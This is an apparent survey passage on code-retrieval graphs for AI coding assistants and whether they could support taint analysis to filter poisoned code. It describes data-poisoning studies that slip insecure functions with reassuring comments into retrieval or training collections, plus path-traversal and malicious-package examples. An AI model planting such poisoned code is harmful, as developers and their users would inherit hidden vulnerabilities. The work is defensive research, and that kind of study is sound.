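When an assistant writes a whole function, the functions that the new function should call are among the most useful things to retrieve, but a call graph cannot list them because the new function has no body yet. RepoScope, the system that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Generation with Call Chain-Aware Multi-View Context*, tries to predict them.

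Its graph has three kinds of node: classes, functions and attributes (variables that belong to a class). Four kinds of edge record that a class contains a member, that a function or attribute yields an object of some class, that a function needs such an object as a parameter, and that one class inherits from another. Two more kinds record calls and imports. The graph has no nodes for individual statements, so it cannot show the order of two operations or whether a check comes between them.

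RepoScope uses "call chain" to mean a path through the four structural relations, rather than the usual series of functions that call one another. If `c` belongs to class C, `d` belongs to class D, and `f` returns an object of class E, the call `c.f(d)` yields two chains, C → `f` → E and D → `f` → E. The second chain includes the argument, which DraCo's relations omit, but it records only that `f` can take an object of class D and doesn't describe any particular value.

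To predict chains for an unwritten function, RepoScope starts from the classes and functions available to it and explores paths of up to five steps. It scores each item on a path by combining two clues. One is how closely the item's name and description resemble those of the target function. The other is how often functions similar to the target call that item or others like it. With the published settings, the score comes to

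score = similarity + 2 log₂(1 + 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of such calls. A perfect similarity adds 1, while a single call adds about 3.2, so the project's existing habits count for much more than the wording. The score of a chain is the average over its items.

RepoScope places up to five chains in the prompt, along with functions that already call the target, similar functions and similar code fragments. It indents methods under their classes to show the model which class each method belongs to. RepoScope also predicts which functions the target would call. These predictions had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for predictions from similarity alone, but many were still wrong. They are suggestions for the model, unlike the calls recorded in the graph, which come from analysing existing code.

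Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured pass@1, the share of functions that pass their tests on the first attempt. On the CoderEval benchmark with DeepSeek-V3, RepoScope reached 59.4%, compared with 50.7% for the best earlier method. On the DevEval benchmark, its gain over the best earlier method ranged from less than 1 point with two of the models to 11 points with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Although RepoScope is designed around a graph, removing the call chains from the prompt lowered DeepSeek-V3's CoderEval result by 4.4 points, less than the 6.8 points lost by removing the functions chosen for their similarity.

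These scores may be too high. A later team found that RepoScope's released code left the target function's tests in the repository, where the retriever could find them. When the team hid the tests, RepoScope scored 36.0% on CoderEval with GPT-4o mini, compared with the 44.9% its developers reported for that model. The team also used 23 more tasks and a different embedding model, so the leak may not explain the whole difference.

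### DyRetriever's temporary graph

*Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DyRetriever, which uses a language model to work out the dependences needed for each request and then discards them instead of keeping a permanent graph.

The model first receives the project's folder structure and a description of the function it has to write. It picks files that look relevant, then picks functions within them as starting points. DyRetriever then repeats a cycle up to ten times. In each round, the model chooses a function, reads its code and its file's import statements, and lists the functions that this code calls, which become candidates for the next round. At the end, the model selects the five most useful functions from all those it has read.

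Language models sometimes invent functions, so DyRetriever searches the repository for each name the model lists and drops any it can't find. This also deliberately removes calls to Python's standard library, because only the project's own code is worth retrieving. The temporary graph therefore has no edges to library functions that open files or run commands. When two functions share a name, matching by name can't guarantee that the model has picked the right one.

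The team checked 60 of these expansion steps by hand and reports that the model found all of a function's dependences in 93.22% of cases. They consider this comparable to conventional tools, for which they cite accuracies between 77.4% and 99.2%. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 84% to 97%. The mistakes tended to occur in functions with hundreds of lines or more than ten calls, where the model listed only some of the dependences.

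The team's main example comes from PyFilesystem, a Python library for working with files. The task was to write a function that splits a path into its parts, and the solution needed an existing function called `normpath`. A similarity-based retriever missed `normpath`, which scored 0.592 when the top five required 0.792. DyRetriever started from two related functions and retrieved `normpath` because both call it.

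RepoScope also missed `normpath`. Liu, Wang and colleagues blame its rule of starting from imported code, since `normpath` was in the same file and needed no import. That is hard to reconcile with RepoScope's published definition, which counts functions in the same file as available. The released program may not follow the definition, or `normpath` may have ranked too low. The failure doesn't show that conventional analysis can't find this dependence, which is an ordinary call within one file.

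The full system, DyCoder, adds a similarity search to DyRetriever. Averaged over three models, it passed the tests on 47.0% of CoderEval tasks, compared with 40.7% for RepoScope, and on 40.8% of DevEval tasks, compared with 38.0%. The paper's headline improvements of 25.63% and 59.73% are relative gains, averaged over competitors that include several weaker systems.

### The cost of building a graph

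In the PyFilesystem example, RepoScope took 261.61 seconds to build its graph, a long wait for a developer who needs one function. Liu, Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which graphs of projects with over 100,000 lines took several hours to build.

They timed each stage on CoderEval with a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder. SimpleRAG in the table is a basic similarity search.

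| System | Indexing (s) | Retrieval (s) | Generation (s) | Total (s) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRAG | 101 | 17 | 9 | 128 | 3,650 |
| RepoScope | 875 | 210 | 11 | 1,096 | 5,110 |
| DyCoder | 86 | 50 | 12 | 148 | 13,090 |

DyCoder was 7.4 times as fast as RepoScope by this count, which includes the time RepoScope takes to build its graph. Without the indexing stage, DyCoder was about 3.5 times as fast. A real assistant could build the graph once, use it for many requests, and update only the parts that changed. How much time the graph adds in practice therefore depends on how often the code changes and how much of the graph each change affects, and the team measured neither.

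DyCoder gains speed by using more tokens. It cost $0.0039 per function, which is very little but about twice as much as RepoScope. On DevEval, which has larger repositories, its token use rose to about 112,000. Also, a later check can't use a temporary graph unless the assistant saves it.

The older systems look much faster, mainly because their reported times leave out building the graph. GraphCoder took 1.08 seconds to retrieve code for a request, compared with 4.73 seconds for ordinary text retrieval, because it stores one entry per statement and skips blank lines and comments. DraCo took 40 to 44 milliseconds to prepare a prompt. Wang and colleagues also give no construction times for GRACE, and warn that it could have speed or memory problems on projects with millions of lines.

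Build time also depends on the type of analysis. GraphCoder builds its graph from syntax trees produced by Tree-sitter, a fast general-purpose parser. RepoScope also uses Tree-sitter but adds Pytype, a tool that infers types in Python code. The 261 seconds is therefore weak evidence of how long a simpler graph, or a graph for another language, would take to build.

### Retrieval in deployed assistants

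Commercial assistants can retrieve code without these graphs by searching an index of embeddings, as Atlassian's system does, or by matching exact text. Visual Studio Code's agents can also look up where a project uses a function, which follows a dependence. Editors usually get this information from a language server, a background program that parses the project and finds definitions and references on request. The server can identify the callers of the shop's export function, but an ordinary list of references doesn't show whether a customer's input reaches a database command inside that function.

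Tao and colleagues give three reasons why few systems record detailed dependences: the analysis differs for each programming language, it becomes complicated across function boundaries, and building the graphs takes a lot of resources. They also describe a move towards agents that choose what to search for and which files to open. One such system, GrepRAG, has a language model write commands for ripgrep, a fast text-search tool. Other systems use agents trained to explore a repository through a terminal.

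In 2025, Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that an agent with search tools did worse than basic similarity search. Using DeepSeek-V3, the agent passed 39% of CoderEval tasks, while similarity search passed 49%. Their models were much weaker than those in current coding agents, so the result may no longer hold. The evidence in favour of graphs has the same limitation, because none of the five systems' developers tested them with the models that power leading assistants in late 2026, which can search a project repeatedly and run the code they write.

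In a product that relies on embeddings, text search and a language server, a dependence filter would have to build its own graph instead of reusing the retriever's. It could do this for the whole project in advance or for the code around each snippet when the snippet arrives.

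## How does taint analysis find a dangerous flow of data?

A dependence graph records which statements use which values, and taint analysis adds whether any of those values are dangerous. Taint analysis marks data from untrusted sources as tainted, follows it through the program, and reports any sensitive operation that tainted data can reach without an adequate check.

An analyst has to specify what counts as untrusted, sensitive and adequate. Semgrep's *Taint analysis overview*, part of the manual for a code-scanning tool, divides the specification into four parts:

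- **Sources** are the places where tracked data enters, such as a call that reads a field from a web request.
- **Sinks** are the sensitive operations, such as opening a file or running a database command.
- **Sanitisers** are operations that make the data safe on the way, by checking or changing it.
- **Propagation rules** describe how taint passes from one value to another. By default, Semgrep passes it through assignments, operators and function calls, from a call's inputs to its result.

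Taint analysis can track data even after a program changes it. CodeQL's *About data flow analysis*, from the manual for GitHub's analysis tool, gives the example `y = x + 1`. An analysis that follows only exact values stops at `x`, because `y` holds a different number. Taint analysis continues to `y`, because whoever controls `x` also controls `y`. Gadey and colleagues call such a step a passthrough, and their examples include trimming, decoding and joining text.

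### A file name from a web request

The program below sends a picture to a visitor's browser. It is a lightly edited example from CodeQL's *Uncontrolled data used in path expression*.

```
1  base = '/server/static/images'
2  name = request.args.get('p')
3  path = os.path.join(base, name)
4  data = open(path, 'rb').read()
5  return data
```

Line 2 reads the file name the visitor requested, line 3 joins it to the name of the picture folder, and line 4 opens the result. The programmer expects names like `cat.jpg`. But in a file path, `..` means "the folder above", so a visitor can send a name that leads out of the picture folder to the system's password file.

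The source here is `request.args.get` and the sink is `open`. The analyser keeps a set *T* of tainted variables and updates it after every statement. For an assignment `x = e`, the rule is

*T*′ = (*T* − {x}) ∪ {x}  if *e* contains a source or uses a variable in *T*

*T*′ = *T* − {x}  otherwise

Giving a variable a safe new value therefore removes its taint.

| After line | Tracked set | Reason |
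|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | The folder name is a constant |
| 2 | `name` | The value comes from a source |
| 3 | `name`, `path` | Joining passes taint from `name` to `path` |
| 4 | `name`, `path`, `data` | `path` reaches the sink, so the analyser reports a flow |

The corrected program checks the path before it opens the file:

```
1  base = '/server/static/images'
2  name = request.args.get('p')
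3  path = os.path.normpath(os.path.join(base, name))
4  if not path.startswith(base + os.sep):
5      raise Exception("not allowed")
6  data = open(path, 'rb').read()
7  return data
```

The function `normpath` works out where the `..` steps lead and returns a path without them. Line 4 then tests whether that path is still inside the picture folder (`os.sep` is the slash between folder names), and line 5 stops the program if it isn't.

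| After line | Tracked set | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | The folder name is a constant |
| 2 | `name` | The value comes from a source |
| 3 | `name`, `path` | Tidying the path does not make it safe |
| 4, test failed | `name`, `path` | Line 5 stops the program before the sink |
| 4, test passed | `name` | The check clears `path` |
| 6 | `name` | `path` is no longer tainted, so there is no report |

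The visitor's original text is still in `name`, and the analyser would report a later line that opened `name` directly.

The check needs both halves, in this order, because a path that climbs out of the folder still begins with the folder's name until line 3 tidies it, and so would pass the test. The test also needs the slash. CodeQL's version leaves it out and would therefore accept a file from a neighbouring folder called `images_old`, although the page labels that version as good. Taint analysis is much better at finding a missing check than a faulty one. For example, an analyser whose rule accepts any test of how a tidied path begins would produce the same table for both versions.

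Where two branches of a program meet, the analyser combines their sets of tainted variables, so a variable counts as tainted if either branch could have tainted it. The analyser goes through each loop repeatedly until the sets stop growing, which must happen eventually because the program has a limited number of variables.

### Taint as a route through a graph

*Precise Interprocedural Dataflow Analysis via Graph Reachability* (Reps, Horwitz and Sagiv, 1995) shows how to turn such tables into a question about a graph for a large class of problems. The graph has a node for every combination of a point in the program and a fact that might hold there, such as "`path` is tainted after line 3", plus one extra node at each point for a fact that always holds.

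In the unsafe picture program, line 2 adds an arrow from the always-true node to `name`, because the request taints `name` whatever happened before. Line 3 adds arrows to `path` from both `base` and `name`. It adds none from the old value of `path`, which the assignment overwrites. The dangerous flow is then an unbroken route:

always true → `name` after line 2 → `path` after line 3 → `open` on line 4

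In the corrected program, the route ends at the check.

The method works only if the analyser can calculate each fact's effect separately and combine the results. Taint meets this condition because one tainted input is enough to taint the output. Reps and colleagues' example, finding variables that may not have a value yet, also meets it. After `a := a - g`, `a` is suspect if either `a` or `g` was suspect before. In *Program Analysis via Graph Reachability*, Reps also treats slicing as a problem of this kind.

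Following every arrow gives false alarms once a program has functions. Suppose that two parts of the website share a function for building paths:

```
def full_path(name):
    return os.path.join(base, name)

a = full_path(request.args.get('p'))    # call 1
b = full_path('logo.png')               # call 2
open(b)
```

Only the fixed name `logo.png` can reach `open`. But the graph contains a route that carries the visitor's text into `full_path` from call 1 and out through the return to call 2, which makes `b` look tainted. No run of the program can follow this route, because a function always returns to the place that called it.

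Reps and colleagues exclude such routes by treating calls and returns as opening and closing brackets. Call 1 opens a bracket that only the return to call 1 can close. The false route opens bracket 1 and closes bracket 2, so the analyser discards it. A valid route can leave brackets open, because the sink may be inside a function that has not yet returned.

This precision makes the search slower. For a program graph with *E* edges and *D* possible facts, the search takes time proportional to at most *ED*³, compared with *ED*² for one that accepts mismatched routes. In tests on C programs with 70 to 142 facts, however, the stricter search took at most 3.4 times as long, far less than the factor of *D* between the two bounds.

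### Shared data and missing library code

Two variables can refer to the same data, which programmers call aliasing. In this example, `queue` and `names` are the same list:

```
names = []
queue = names
queue.append(request.args.get('p'))
open(names[0])
```

The visitor's text reaches `open`, but an analyser that tracks only variable names may mark `queue` as tainted and miss `names`. CodeQL lists aliasing among the main obstacles to an accurate graph, because one write can change what several variables refer to. Lists also cause the opposite error, a false alarm. *Scalable Language Agnostic Taint Tracking using Explicit Data Dependencies* (Baker Effendi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis engine that marks a whole collection as tainted if one item in it is, so it would raise an alarm even if the program opened a different, harmless item.

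Library functions are a more common problem, because a program usually calls far more code than the analyser is given. Even in the example above, `queue` becomes tainted only if the analyser has a rule that `append` puts its input into the list. In a similar example from Semgrep, a program adds a visitor's input to a set and later passes a random element of that set to a sink. Semgrep misses this flow until somebody writes a propagation rule for `add`.

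Baker Effendi and colleagues built their engine for Joern, an open-source code analysis platform that makes the opposite assumption. Joern treats an unknown function as able to pass taint from any argument to every other argument, to the result, and to the object the function belongs to. Joern's *Custom Data-Flow Semantics* illustrates this with the call `x = foo.bar(a, b)`, where `a` is tainted and `bar` passes the taint only to `x`. Without further information, Joern also marks `b` and `foo` as tainted, so two of the four tainted items are false alarms.

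An analyst can correct this with a short model of the function. The model for `bar` is `1->-1 0->0 1->1 2->2`, where 1 and 2 are the arguments, 0 is the object and −1 is the result. The first entry passes taint from `a` to `x`, and the others preserve any taint already on the object and arguments. Joern assumes that any flow missing from the model cannot happen, so an incomplete model can hide a real flow, whereas the default for an unknown function only adds false ones. Baker Effendi and colleagues also consider it impractical to write models by hand for a large collection of libraries.

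Their engine reduces some of that work by treating every function as unknown when it builds the graph. It applies the models only when an analyst runs a search, so adding a model doesn't require a new graph. The search starts at the sinks and works backwards. Each step stays inside one function, which lets the computer process many steps at once. If the search reaches a function's parameter, it continues at the places that call the function, up to a fixed number of calls. The search can miss a source beyond that limit.

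Sometimes the analyser can't determine which function a call will run, because the program selects the function only while it is running. Joern then creates an empty stand-in for the function and treats the call like one to an unknown library.

### Code property graphs

Tracing data alone does not show whether a check comes in time. Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren introduced the program dependence graph in *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization* (1987) for use in compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine to run. They wanted to find operations that could run in parallel, so they left out any ordering of statements that the dependences did not require.

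That omission can matter for security. Suppose the picture program calls a function `verify(path)`, which stops the program if the path is bad, and then calls `open(path)`. Both calls depend on the line that defines `path`, but neither uses a value from the other. If the graph doesn't show that `verify` can stop the program, the graph looks the same whether the check comes before the file is opened or afterwards, when it is useless.

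*Modeling and Discovering Vulnerabilities with Code Property Graphs* (Yamaguchi, Golde and colleagues, 2014) solves this by merging the program dependence graph with a control-flow graph and a syntax tree. The control-flow graph supplies the missing order, and the syntax tree shows details such as `path` being the first argument of `open`. All three have a node for each statement, so a search can switch from one to another at any statement. GRACE links similar graphs, but uses them to rank snippets.

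In a code property graph, a taint-style flaw consists of a source statement *v*₀ and a sink statement *v*ₙ that meet two conditions:

1. A chain of data dependences *v*₀ → *v*₁ → … → *v*ₙ connects them.
2. For each link in the chain, the program has some order of execution from *v*ᵢ to *v*ᵢ₊₁ in which no statement redefines the variable and no statement matches the description of a sanitiser.

One unchecked route is enough to meet the second condition, so the search still reports the flow if a programmer checks the path in one branch but forgets to in the other.

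Yamaguchi and colleagues tried this on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. To find buffer overflows, they treated operations that bring in data from ordinary programs as sources and the length given to a memory-copying operation as the sink. The search returned 11 functions, seven of which had a previously unknown flaw. This search and three others found 18 new vulnerabilities in total. Building the graph for about 1.3 million lines of code took 110 minutes on a laptop, but running the searches took less than 40 seconds.

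Seven out of 11 is a very good result for so large a program, although it depends heavily on lists written specially for the kernel. The team also counted any comparison involving the length as a sanitiser, even though, as they point out, the comparison might be wrong. This reduced false alarms but risked missing flaws. Their program did not trace data from one function into another, which later versions of Joern can do.

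They also examined all 88 kernel vulnerabilities reported in 2012, which fell into 12 types. Searches of the combined graph could describe ten of these, though not every case of each. The other two were race conditions, which depend on the timing of events while the program runs, and design errors, which an analyser can't recognise without a description of the intended design. Together they accounted for 16 of the 88 vulnerabilities.

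### Soundness and precision

An analysis is sound if its result covers everything the program could do when it runs, so a sound taint analysis never misses a possible flow. An analysis is precise to the degree that it avoids reporting things that cannot happen, and tests usually measure precision as the share of flagged items that are bad. A tool that flagged every program would be sound but useless, because it would not separate safe programs from dangerous ones. The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the exact answer for every program.

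Practical tools don't achieve full soundness either. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) that they knew of no sound whole-program analyser that could handle industrial programs in a mainstream language. The obstacle is a few language features that could do almost anything. JavaScript's `eval`, for instance, runs text as code. If an analyser can't work out that text in advance, to be sound it would have to assume that `eval` might change any variable or call any function. Almost everything would then look tainted, and following so many possible flows would make the analysis very slow.

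Most tools therefore treat `eval` as doing nothing unless they can determine the text it will run. Livshits and colleagues call an analysis "soundy" if it covers most of a language fully and leaves out a few features that experts know about. They don't object to the practice, but they want tool developers to state what they have left out, because very few large JavaScript programs avoid `eval`.

Semgrep's *Dataflow analysis engine overview* does this and says users should expect both false alarms and missed flows. The table shows how some design choices in Semgrep and Joern lead to each kind of error.

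| Choice | Tool | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Include routes through the code that no run can take | Semgrep | False alarm |
| Let an unknown function spread taint to everything it handles | Joern | False alarm |
| Mark a whole collection because of one item | Joern | False alarm |
| Ignore the effects of `eval` | Semgrep | Missed flow |
| Skip language constructs that the tool doesn't support | Semgrep | Either |
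| Stay within one function, except in the paid version | Semgrep | Missed flow |

CodeQL lets the analyst choose between local and global analysis. Local analysis stays within one function and is fast and usually precise. Global analysis follows data through the whole program, but it takes more time and needs narrower lists of sources and sinks.

Whether false alarms or missed errors are worse depends on the use. Bertrand Meyer, a computer scientist writing in Communications of the ACM, argues that false alarms generally do less damage. Livshits and colleagues reply in effect that many users, including people looking for security flaws, can tolerate some misses. Their argument is reasonable for accidental flaws, which programmers aren't trying to hide from the tool, but weaker for poisoned code, whose author can look up which features the tool ignores.

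### From careless flaws to malicious code

So far, the danger has come from a stranger's input reaching a sensitive operation because a well-meaning programmer forgot a check. In malicious code, the programmer is the attacker, and the data often travels the other way. The program may read a password stored on the machine and send it to a stranger, or it may download content and run it. The analysis can search the graph in the same way, but it needs different lists of sources and sinks.

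| | Careless flaw | Malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Input from a stranger, such as a requested file name | Secrets on the machine, or content downloaded from the internet |
| Sink | Opening a file, querying a database, copying memory | Sending data out, running a command, running text as code |
| Sanitiser | A check that suits the sink | Usually none |

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection*, compiled lists of the second kind for npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. They started from an earlier list for Python and added operations from reported attacks, for a total of 256. Of these, 57 are sources that gather information, for example from `process.env`, which holds a program's settings and often its passwords and access keys. The 71 sinks include running commands, disguising code and deleting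 files. The remaining 128 operations handle files or network connections and can be either sources, such as reading a file, or sinks, such as writing one.

The team searches each package for operations that appear on the two lists. They then use Joern to find flows from each group of sources in the package to each group of sinks, with a limit of three minutes per package. They keep the statements along each flow and discard the rest of the code.

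The lists contain no sanitisers, and it is hard to think of any that would fit, because no check makes it acceptable to send a user's password to a stranger in the way that a check can make a visitor's file name safe to open. But harmless programs send data out too. A search with file reads as sources and network replies as sinks would report even the corrected picture program, whose purpose is to read a file and send its contents over the network.

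A flow between two listed operations therefore suggests malice less strongly than an unchecked flow suggests an accidental flaw. Nguyen and colleagues use a language model to score each extracted flow from 0 to 1 for malice. They flag a package if any of its flows scores at least 0.8, and chose this high threshold partly because harmless packages, such as build tools, also run commands.

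## Could a graph built for retrieval do the work of taint analysis?

A missing link in a retrieval graph may deprive the model of one useful snippet, but in taint analysis it can hide an attack. Because retrievers can tolerate such gaps, their graphs tend to omit links that a security check needs. GraphCoder's graph covers the flow of values inside a single function, and GRACE's also covers calls between functions, so an analyser could reuse much of both. DraCo and DyRetriever discard links that taint analysis depends on, and none of the four systems records which operations are dangerous.

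These conclusions are inferences from the systems' published designs, because nobody appears to have published a test of a retrieval graph as a filter for poisoned code. *AgentArmor* (2025) notes that program dependence graphs support slicing, taint tracking and bug finding, a good reason to expect some overlap. But AgentArmor defends against prompt injection by analysing a record of an agent's actions at runtime, not the code it retrieved.

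### The two kinds of graph compared

| What taint analysis needs | GraphCoder | DraCo | GRACE | DyRetriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow of values inside a function | Yes | Only where it reveals a type | Yes | No |
| Calls between functions | No | Return types only | Yes | Yes, but not callers |
| Links across files | No | Through imports | Imports, references and calls | Calls and some imports |
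| Models of library functions | None | None | None | None, and it drops library calls |
| Order and conditions, to place a sanitiser | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Completeness | Every statement, in capped slices | Leaves out links that don't affect types | Not measured | Up to ten functions per request |
| Labels for sources, sinks and sanitisers | None | None | None | None |

The missing labels are the easiest gap to close. GraphCoder and GRACE keep the source code of each statement, so an analyser could search it for names on a list of sinks, such as `open`. But labels don't help if the graph is missing the path between a source and a sink.

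Library functions are harder to handle. A graph of statements links the line that defines `name` to `path = os.path.join(base, name)`, and links that line to any later use of `path`. An analyser that followed these links would in effect assume that every library function passes taint from its inputs to its result. That is right for `join` but wrong for `len`, which returns only a number. The analyser would probably also miss the text that `queue.append(name)` adds to a list, because Liu, Yu and colleagues base data dependence on assignments and that line contains none.

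DyRetriever finds the functions that a given function calls, but not its callers. Liu, Wang and colleagues explain that a function's own code and its file's imports show what it calls, while finding its callers would require searching the whole project. Taint analysis often needs the callers because they determine whether a parameter holds a visitor's text or a fixed name.

DyRetriever's errors also matter more for security than for retrieval. If errors are independent, the 93% accuracy the team measured implies that the chance of ten steps without a missing link is 0.93¹⁰, or roughly a half. A particular flow may need only two or three of those links, so the chance of missing it would be lower, but the team's check did not measure how often whole flows are missed.

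### What DraCo drops from `v = f(p)`

In Cheng and colleagues' example `v = f(p)`, DraCo keeps the link from `f` to `v` because `f` usually determines the type of `v`. DraCo ignores `p`.

If a visitor to a website supplied `p`, a taint analyser has to work out whether any of the visitor's text survives in `v`. Here are three possible functions:

| Function | What it returns | Type of `v` | Does the visitor's text reach `v`? |
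|---|---|---|---|
| `full_path(p)` | A folder name joined to `p` | Text | Yes |
| `fingerprint(p)` | A fixed-length code computed from `p` | Text | No |
| `len(p)` | The length of `p` | Number | No |

The first two functions return the same type, so DraCo's relations would look the same for both. But only the first could let a visitor choose which file the program opens.

The same thing happens in DraCo's example from the signal-recording project. The code gets `newSignal` by calling `getSignalByName` with the argument `newChannelName`. DraCo links the call to `newSignal` but prunes the argument because it does not affect the type, as Cheng and colleagues explain in their appendix. If `newChannelName` came from a web request, the graph would contain no route from the request to `newSignal`, even if the request were labeled.

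DraCo's data-flow graph also cannot contain cycles, so it cannot link a value computed in one iteration of a loop back to an earlier statement that uses it in the next.

DraCo could still help an analyser find code, for instance by supplying the body of `full_path` from another file. The analyser would have to work out how data flows through that function itself.

### What GraphCoder's slices leave out

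GraphCoder records the right relations inside a function but cuts them into small slices. Liu, Yu and colleagues illustrate this with 13 lines of neural network code. Line 13 adds two values. One comes from line 2, which runs only if the condition on line 1 is true. The other comes from line 12, which uses the result of a call on lines 7 to 9. That call uses a value from line 6.

| Slice from line 13 | Lines included |
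|---|---|
| Ordinary backward slice | 1, 2, 6, 7–9, 12, 13 |
| GraphCoder, one step back | 2, 7–9, 12, 13 |
| GraphCoder, five steps back | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7–9, 10, 11, 12, 13 |

The team printed the one-step slice. Running their algorithm with the five-step limit from their experiments adds line 6, but also four lines that have no effect on line 13, and the slice still lacks the condition on line 1. GraphCoder includes line 2 only because line 13 directly depends on it, and does not go on to add what line 2 depends on.

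In a program that opens files, the missing condition could be the check that makes a path safe. An analyser that relied on one slice might then report a flow that the program blocks. It could also miss a real flow if the source lay outside the slice.

GraphCoder keeps a slice for every statement, so the stored data are more complete than any single slice. An analyser could find line 1 by opening the slice for line 2, and could rebuild the dependences within the function by moving from slice to slice. It would still have to stop at calls, because GraphCoder doesn't record how values enter or leave other functions.

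### Why GRACE's extra links don't make it a security check

GRACE has more of the links that taint analysis needs than the other three systems, because it records data flow, control flow and calls together. An analyser would still have to match every argument with the parameter that receives it, and pair each call with its own return to avoid following paths the program could never take.

GRACE uses all this information to measure resemblance, whereas taint analysis checks whether data can follow a particular route. Removing a check on a file name may delete only two or three statements from a function, so the safe and unsafe versions could get almost the same score. This is a particular problem with poison like that of Gadey and colleagues, who deliberately kept the safe function's task and structure when they introduced the flaw.

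GRACE's rule against near-duplicates could even keep the safe version out of the prompt. After choosing its first snippet, GRACE adjusts the scores of the rest:

adjusted score = *λ* × score − (1 − *λ*) × similarity to the closest chosen snippet

Suppose *λ* is 0.7 and GRACE has already chosen a poisoned function. The safe original has a score of 0.79 and a similarity to the poisoned version of 0.98, so its adjusted score is 0.26. A loosely related function with a score of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.40 has an adjusted score of 0.30, so GRACE chooses it instead. If the safe version had ranked first, the same rule would have penalized the poisoned one, because the rule doesn't distinguish safe code from poisoned code.

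The merging step creates another difficulty. Wang and colleagues link the graphs and also combine nodes that GRACE treats as equivalent. If GRACE merged matching statements from two functions, only one of which has a check, the combined graph could make the check appear to apply to both. A taint analyser would need the graphs from before this step.

The quality of the edges is also unknown. Wang and colleagues tested whether GRACE improved completions, which it can do even if some edges are missing or wrong.

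### Project graphs and isolated poison

All four systems build their graphs from the project that the developer is editing, while the main poisoning studies put the poison in external collections. Lin et al. and Gadey et al. both add individual functions without the projects they came from. None of the four retrieval systems would normally have a graph of that code.

The programming languages differ too. C and C++ account for 62% of the functions in Lin and colleagues' dataset, and Gadey and colleagues wrote their poisoned code in Java and C. The GraphCoder and GRACE evaluations cover Python and Java, and the DraCo and DyRetriever evaluations cover only Python. A C function is also especially hard to interpret in isolation, because its types and constants are often defined in separate files.

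One study of deliberate poisoning, by Štorek and colleagues, is set inside the developer's project, where a retrieval graph could exist. But its attacker changes shared code without changing its behaviour, so even a perfect dependence graph would show no dangerous flow. Published research therefore offers no good test case that combines a full project graph with poison that taint analysis is designed to find. The closest is Sun and colleagues' work on existing flaws in C and C++ projects, which did not involve an attacker.

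### When callers, imports or checks are missing

This function from an external collection reads a report from a folder:

```
from helpers import clean_name

def read_report(name):
    path = os.path.join(REPORTS, clean_name(name))
    return open(path).read()
```

An analyser needs the callers to determine whether `name` comes from a stranger or from a fixed list of reports, and it needs the imported file to determine whether `clean_name` removes dangerous parts of a path or only trims spaces. The function's name is poor evidence that it makes the path safe, because an attacker can choose a reassuring name as easily as write false safety comments like those Gadey and colleagues added to their poisoned code. A missing check inside `read_report` doesn't settle whether the code is vulnerable either, because a caller may already have checked `name`.

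A cautious analyser that treats every parameter as tainted, and every unknown function as passing taint along, would flag `read_report`. In an ordinary scan of the original project, this would be a false alarm if every caller checked the name first. The alarm is more useful in retrieval, because the model may copy the function into a program whose callers don't check the name.

Treating parameters as unsafe would make the analyser flag many harmless helper functions that open files or query databases. If it instead assumed that parameters were safe, it would miss any flaw whose source was in a caller. Nobody has measured this trade-off on retrieved snippets.

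An isolated function is easier to judge if it contains both the source and the sink, because the analyser doesn't need the callers. Gadey and colleagues' Java example has this form, since the function reads a file name from a web request and opens that file itself. A filter might therefore do better on their poisoned code than on Lin and colleagues' functions, which come from real projects where the source, or a check missing from the function, may be elsewhere.

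*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) is the nearest published test of a filter on isolated code. It concerns training data, but the items checked are similar short Python snippets, averaging 44 tokens for secure code and 50 for insecure code. The dataset has 1,610 description-code pairs, including 375 cases where the same description has both a secure and an insecure version. The attack replaces secure versions with insecure ones and leaves no unusual word or pattern to detect.

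Improta scanned the training set with the open-source version of Semgrep, using security rules for Python. Semgrep was practical because it can check small snippets without compiling them. The scan produced false alarms and misses. Two other methods, which looked for unusual patterns inside the trained models, also failed to separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

This result is discouraging for simple scanning, but it is weaker evidence about taint analysis. Improta describes the scan as matching patterns in the code's syntax, so the scan did not test how well a full dependence graph would perform. The dataset also includes insecure settings and poor protection of data, and many such flaws involve no flow from a source to a sink.

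### Checking when code enters the index or when a request arrives

A system that checks code during indexing still has the whole project, including callers and imported files, and can reuse one analysis for many requests. The curator of an external collection also has this context when starting from complete repositories, but loses it after saving only individual functions.

Published build times vary widely. DraCo takes an average of 54 to 61 milliseconds to prepare a repository of about 25 to 30 files, but it records too little for taint analysis. A code property graph records enough, but at the speed Yamaguchi and colleagues reported for the Linux kernel in 2014, building one for a 10,000-line project would take just under a minute. That would be acceptable for a first indexing but slow to repeat after every edit.

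The system can't always reanalyse only the file that changed. If someone deletes a check from a function that calls `read_report`, the text of `read_report` stays the same, but a visitor may now be able to choose which file it reads, so a stored verdict on `read_report` would be out of date. The system would need the call graph to find the affected code, and would have to analyse that code before an assistant retrieved it. GitHub's index can take in changes within seconds, which leaves little time for this.

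Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when a filter checks a whole collection. Gadey and colleagues' collection had 85 poisoned functions among about 12,100. A filter that caught all 85 but wrongly flagged 5% of the safe functions would raise about 690 alarms, and only one in eight would be correct. Discarding everything it flagged would remove 5% of the assistant's safe examples, which may be tolerable. Reviewing the alarms by hand would be feasible for a collection of this size, but not for one with millions of functions.

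A check at request time examines far fewer snippets, and it can be fast if a graph already exists. GraphCoder spends only 0.03 seconds of its retrieval time comparing graphs. A taint search is a different operation, but GraphCoder's timing suggests that reading a stored graph of a few snippets need not cause a noticeable delay.

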